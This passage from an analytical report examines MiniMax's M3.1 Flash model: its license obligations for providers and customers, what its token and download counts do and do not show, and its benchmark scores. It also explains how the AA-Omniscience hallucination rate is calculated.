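Providers use the weights commercially, so the M3 wording requires them to display the "Built with" credit and, if they are above the $20 million threshold, to get MiniMax's written authorization. Neither ModelIndex.ai's price list nor the two outage reports contain a statement from any provider about authorization for M3.1 Flash.

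The lack of a published authorization isn't evidence of a violation, because an authorization would normally be a private contract that a company has little reason to publish. MiniMax presented Together AI, Fireworks and the other four as partners, so it clearly knew about their plans and wanted them to go ahead. It would be strange for MiniMax to then accuse them of hosting the model without permission. InferenceNet, Parasail and Wafer don't appear in press reports of the partner list, so a customer can't draw the same conclusion about them. They may be small enough to need only an email, or they may have separate agreements.

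The credit is easier to check because it must be public and prominent. A provider could display it on its page for M3.1 Flash, as NVIDIA did for M3.

Customers are also bound by the hosting provider's terms, which can be more restrictive than MiniMax's. For example, NVIDIA applies its own trial terms and evaluation license to its trial service for M3, and describes the model as ready for non-commercial use. A startup can't build a product on that service, even if MiniMax's license allows it to use M3 commercially.

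The duties are clearer for a customer who rents GPUs from a company like Modal and loads the weights there. That customer has obtained a copy of the model and is using it, so they probably owe MiniMax the credit and the email. With an ordinary API, the provider holds the copy. Two customers of the same cloud company could therefore have different duties if one rents GPUs and the other uses an API.

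Customers won't learn any of this from websites that compare models. ModelIndex.ai lists the license as "Open weights" in one place and "other" in another. Artificial Analysis marks the model "Open" in its MiniMax overview, although it has a separate label, "Commercial Use Restricted", for models with conditions on commercial use.

### What the token counts measure

| Count | Period | Who counted | Price to users |
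|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 trillion tokens | September 24 | OpenCode | Free preview |
| More than 200 trillion tokens | Space Bunny's anonymous run, from September 23 | MiniMax | Free preview |
| More than 100 trillion tokens | First 72 hours after the October 19 launch | MiniMax | Paid API and subscriptions |

The OpenCode figure, reported by EconoTimes, comes from the platform's own data. Space Bunny processed more tokens there that day, its second, than any other model. Nobody yet knew who had made it, so the interest didn't come from MiniMax's reputation. Much of it can be explained by the model being free, since an agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon and programmers normally pay for them.

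MiniMax counted 200 trillion tokens across all of Space Bunny's traffic, an average of about 7.7 trillion per day if the run lasted the full 26 days until the launch. After the launch, the average rose to more than 33 trillion per day, even though the free preview had ended. The later figure is a better sign of real demand, but the two counts may not cover the same services.

The 72-hour figure is physically plausible. It works out to about 386 million tokens per second. At the 100,000 tokens per second per GPU that SGLang's developers report for agent work, MiniMax would have needed about 3,900 GPUs. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for M3 on B300s, it would have needed about 9,100. A company that serves models worldwide could rent even the larger number.

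Most of these tokens were probably text that agents resent with each step. If all the traffic resembled the agent step above, 100 trillion tokens would be about 976 million steps, and the model would have generated only about 490 billion of the tokens. At MiniMax's list price, this traffic would cost roughly $2 million. The actual cost could be several times higher if users sent less repeated text, or lower if many had subscriptions.

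The count also can't be converted into a number of people. It could come from about 680,000 programmers whose agents each take one step per minute for eight hours a day, or from about 38,000 agents that take six steps per minute around the clock. An agent that gets stuck and tries the same thing 20 times adds more tokens than one that succeeds at once, so heavy use doesn't necessarily mean users were satisfied.

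All three counts ended before the weights were public. The launch was on the evening of October 19 in Beijing, so the 72 hours ended on the evening of October 22, and the first report of the weights came the next morning. None of the counted tokens could have come from downloaded copies. The model already had users before the weights were released, which gave providers a commercial reason to host it.

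### Downloads

The model's Hugging Face page had 357 downloads and 105 likes when ModelIndex.ai recorded its prices on October 23. By October 24 it had 5,789 downloads and 303 likes.

Hugging Face at one point showed 189,018 downloads of M3 in a month, or about 6,300 per day. M3.1 Flash started at roughly the same daily rate as its predecessor. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash averaged about ten times that rate in its first week.

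The download count isn't a good measure of how many people use the model, on the first day or later. Hugging Face counts requests for certain small files, such as the model's configuration, and doesn't check whether anyone received all 250 gigabytes. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the full download takes about five and a half hours at best, so few home users could have finished by the time the counter reached 357.

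Repeated and automated requests inflate the download count. Software may request the configuration file each time it starts, so a programmer who restarts a test server ten times could appear as ten downloads. Automated systems that test or scan new models also request the file, even though nobody may plan to use the model.

Other factors make the download count too low, and they matter more for a model of this size. Together AI can download the weights once, copy them to all its servers and serve thousands of customers. People in China may use ModelScope instead, and companies can share copies on their own networks. Downloads of Unsloth's quantized files are counted on Unsloth's page, not MiniMax's. Most people with a Mac or a workstation need one of these files, so MiniMax's count leaves out many home users.

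Hugging Face's download count covers only the last month, so by late November the number on the M3.1 Flash page no longer included the release week. A fall after that would be normal for any model and wouldn't mean that existing users had stopped using it, because they already have the files.

Derived models are somewhat better evidence of interest, since making one takes work. Unsloth's eight quantized files count as one sign of interest because they came from a single project. With M3, the copies described in earlier sections came from several independent groups, and nearly all of them changed the number format so that the model would run on particular hardware. A version fine-tuned for a special subject would show deeper interest, because someone would have had to collect training data and pay for the training. Fine-tuning a model with 428 billion parameters is expensive, so even a successful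 model of this size may have few fine-tuned versions.

The outages at Fireworks and Together AI show that both companies still offered the model in November, two to three weeks after its release, but they don't show how much traffic it had.

### Independent scores

M3.1 Flash scores 29 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, compared with 19 for M3. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so these scores are stronger evidence of an improvement than MiniMax's own benchmark results.

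| | M3.1 Flash | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 29 | 19 |
| Cost per task | $0.49 | $1.29 |
| Time per task | 17.1 minutes | 17.6 minutes |
| Wait for the first token of the answer, including reasoning | 50 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Failed requests | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Artificial Analysis measured a 62% drop in the cost per task. MiniMax says that agent tasks cost 70% less than with M3, according to EconoTimes, and the new prices are enough to explain that figure. MiniMax halved the prices of new input and output, and cut the price of cached input by three quarters, from $0.06 per million tokens (listed in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. MiniMax-M3*) to $0.015. The agent step above would have cost $0.0072 with M3, so it is now 71% cheaper, even with the same number of tokens. Tasks with less repeated text benefit less, which would explain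 why Artificial Analysis measured a smaller saving.

M3.1 Flash takes about as long per task as M3, although MiniMax reports a median speed of more than 170 tokens per second for M3.1 Flash and Artificial Analysis measured 88 for M3. M3.1 Flash probably writes more tokens per task, which offsets most of the gain in speed. A programmer who switches from M3 would pay less and get better results, but would not necessarily get them sooner.

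Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. M3 scored 30 on an earlier version and 19 on version 5.0.1, which replaced several tests with harder ones. Someone who compared M3.1 Flash's 29 with M3's old score of 30 would wrongly conclude that the new model was slightly worse.

MiniMax's own results look much better than the index score of 29. The company reports 62.2 on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that involve several online services, compared with 50.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 45.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Developpez.com's *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax*. Both scores can be right. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Artificial Analysis' variant of AutomationBench counts for only 5% of version 5.0 of the index, while coding and science count for 25% each. A model can therefore be excellent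 at routine office work and still have a low total because it struggles with research physics or difficult software projects.

For a company that wants to automate invoices, the AutomationBench result is more relevant than the index, but it needs independent confirmation. The obvious place to look for that is the variant run by Artificial Analysis. M3 scored 21% on that variant and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32%. Both scores are far below those MiniMax reports for newer models on its own version of the test, so results from the two versions shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

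### The hallucination rate

Developpez.com also warns in its headline that M3.1 Flash has a high hallucination rate, but gives no number there. In AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions that Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The rate is 100% for a model that always guesses, however much it knows, and 0% for one that says so whenever it doesn't know the answer.

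M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions, the lowest share among comparable models at the time, according to Artificial Analysis. It got 15.0% of all the questions right, and its hallucination rate was 16.1%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 15 correctly and 14 incorrectly, and declined to answer 69. The other two answers were presumably partly right.

A higher hallucination rate for M3.1 Flash would mean that when it can't answer correctly, it more often gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It wouldn't necessarily get fewer questions right. Suppose it attempted 80 of the 100 questions and got 25 right and 55 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 73%, although it had answered ten more questions correctly than M3. Most users would still prefer M3 for looking up facts, because they couldn't tell M3.1 Flash's wrong answers from its right ones.

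This change would barely affect the Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for 5%. In the example, the extra right answers would add 1 point and the extra guesses would subtract about 2.9, so the total would fall by less than 2 points. M3.1 Flash's 10-point lead over M3 is therefore consistent with Developpez.com's warning. Judging the model's factual reliability requires its separate AA-Omniscience result.

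The problem matters more for some tasks than for others. If a coding agent invents a function name, the program usually fails and the agent can correct the mistake, but an invented court case in a legal memo triggers no such error. M3.1 Flash is a safer choice for tasks where a program can check the result or where the model works from documents the user supplies.

### Reasons to use it or avoid it

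Reviewers mostly recommend the model for its price. *大肥鱼遇劲敌* (李娜, 2026), a hands-on test that the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 published two days after the launch, presents M3.1 Flash as a new move in a price war. According to the article, MiniMax now charges all day what DeepSeek charges only at off-peak times. This benefits programmers who work during DeepSeek's peak hours much more than companies that can run their jobs at night. The headline also credits the model with first place in agent tasks, a strength MiniMax emphasizes too.

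This praise applies to the hosted model. The review appeared on October 21, before anyone except MiniMax's partners could run the weights, and the low price is what MiniMax charges for API access. Developers who want to download the weights have other reasons, such as privacy, which they have to weigh against the hardware and the license. MiniMax's licenses have put off some of these developers before, including the M2.7 user who worried about projects that might later earn a little money.

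By December, people choosing a hosted model could also pick MiniMax's newer M4. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives it a score of 47 on version 5.0.2 of the index, which uses a newer release of one test than 5.0.1. At $1.74 per task, M4 costs about three and a half times as much as M3.1 Flash. The extra money would buy little for routine work that M3.1 Flash already does well, but the 18-point difference in scores is large enough to matter for difficult programming.

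M4 is proprietary and available only from MiniMax, so users can't run it privately or buy access from Together AI. However, M3.1 Flash was also closed for its first four days, and MiniMax could still publish M4's weights.
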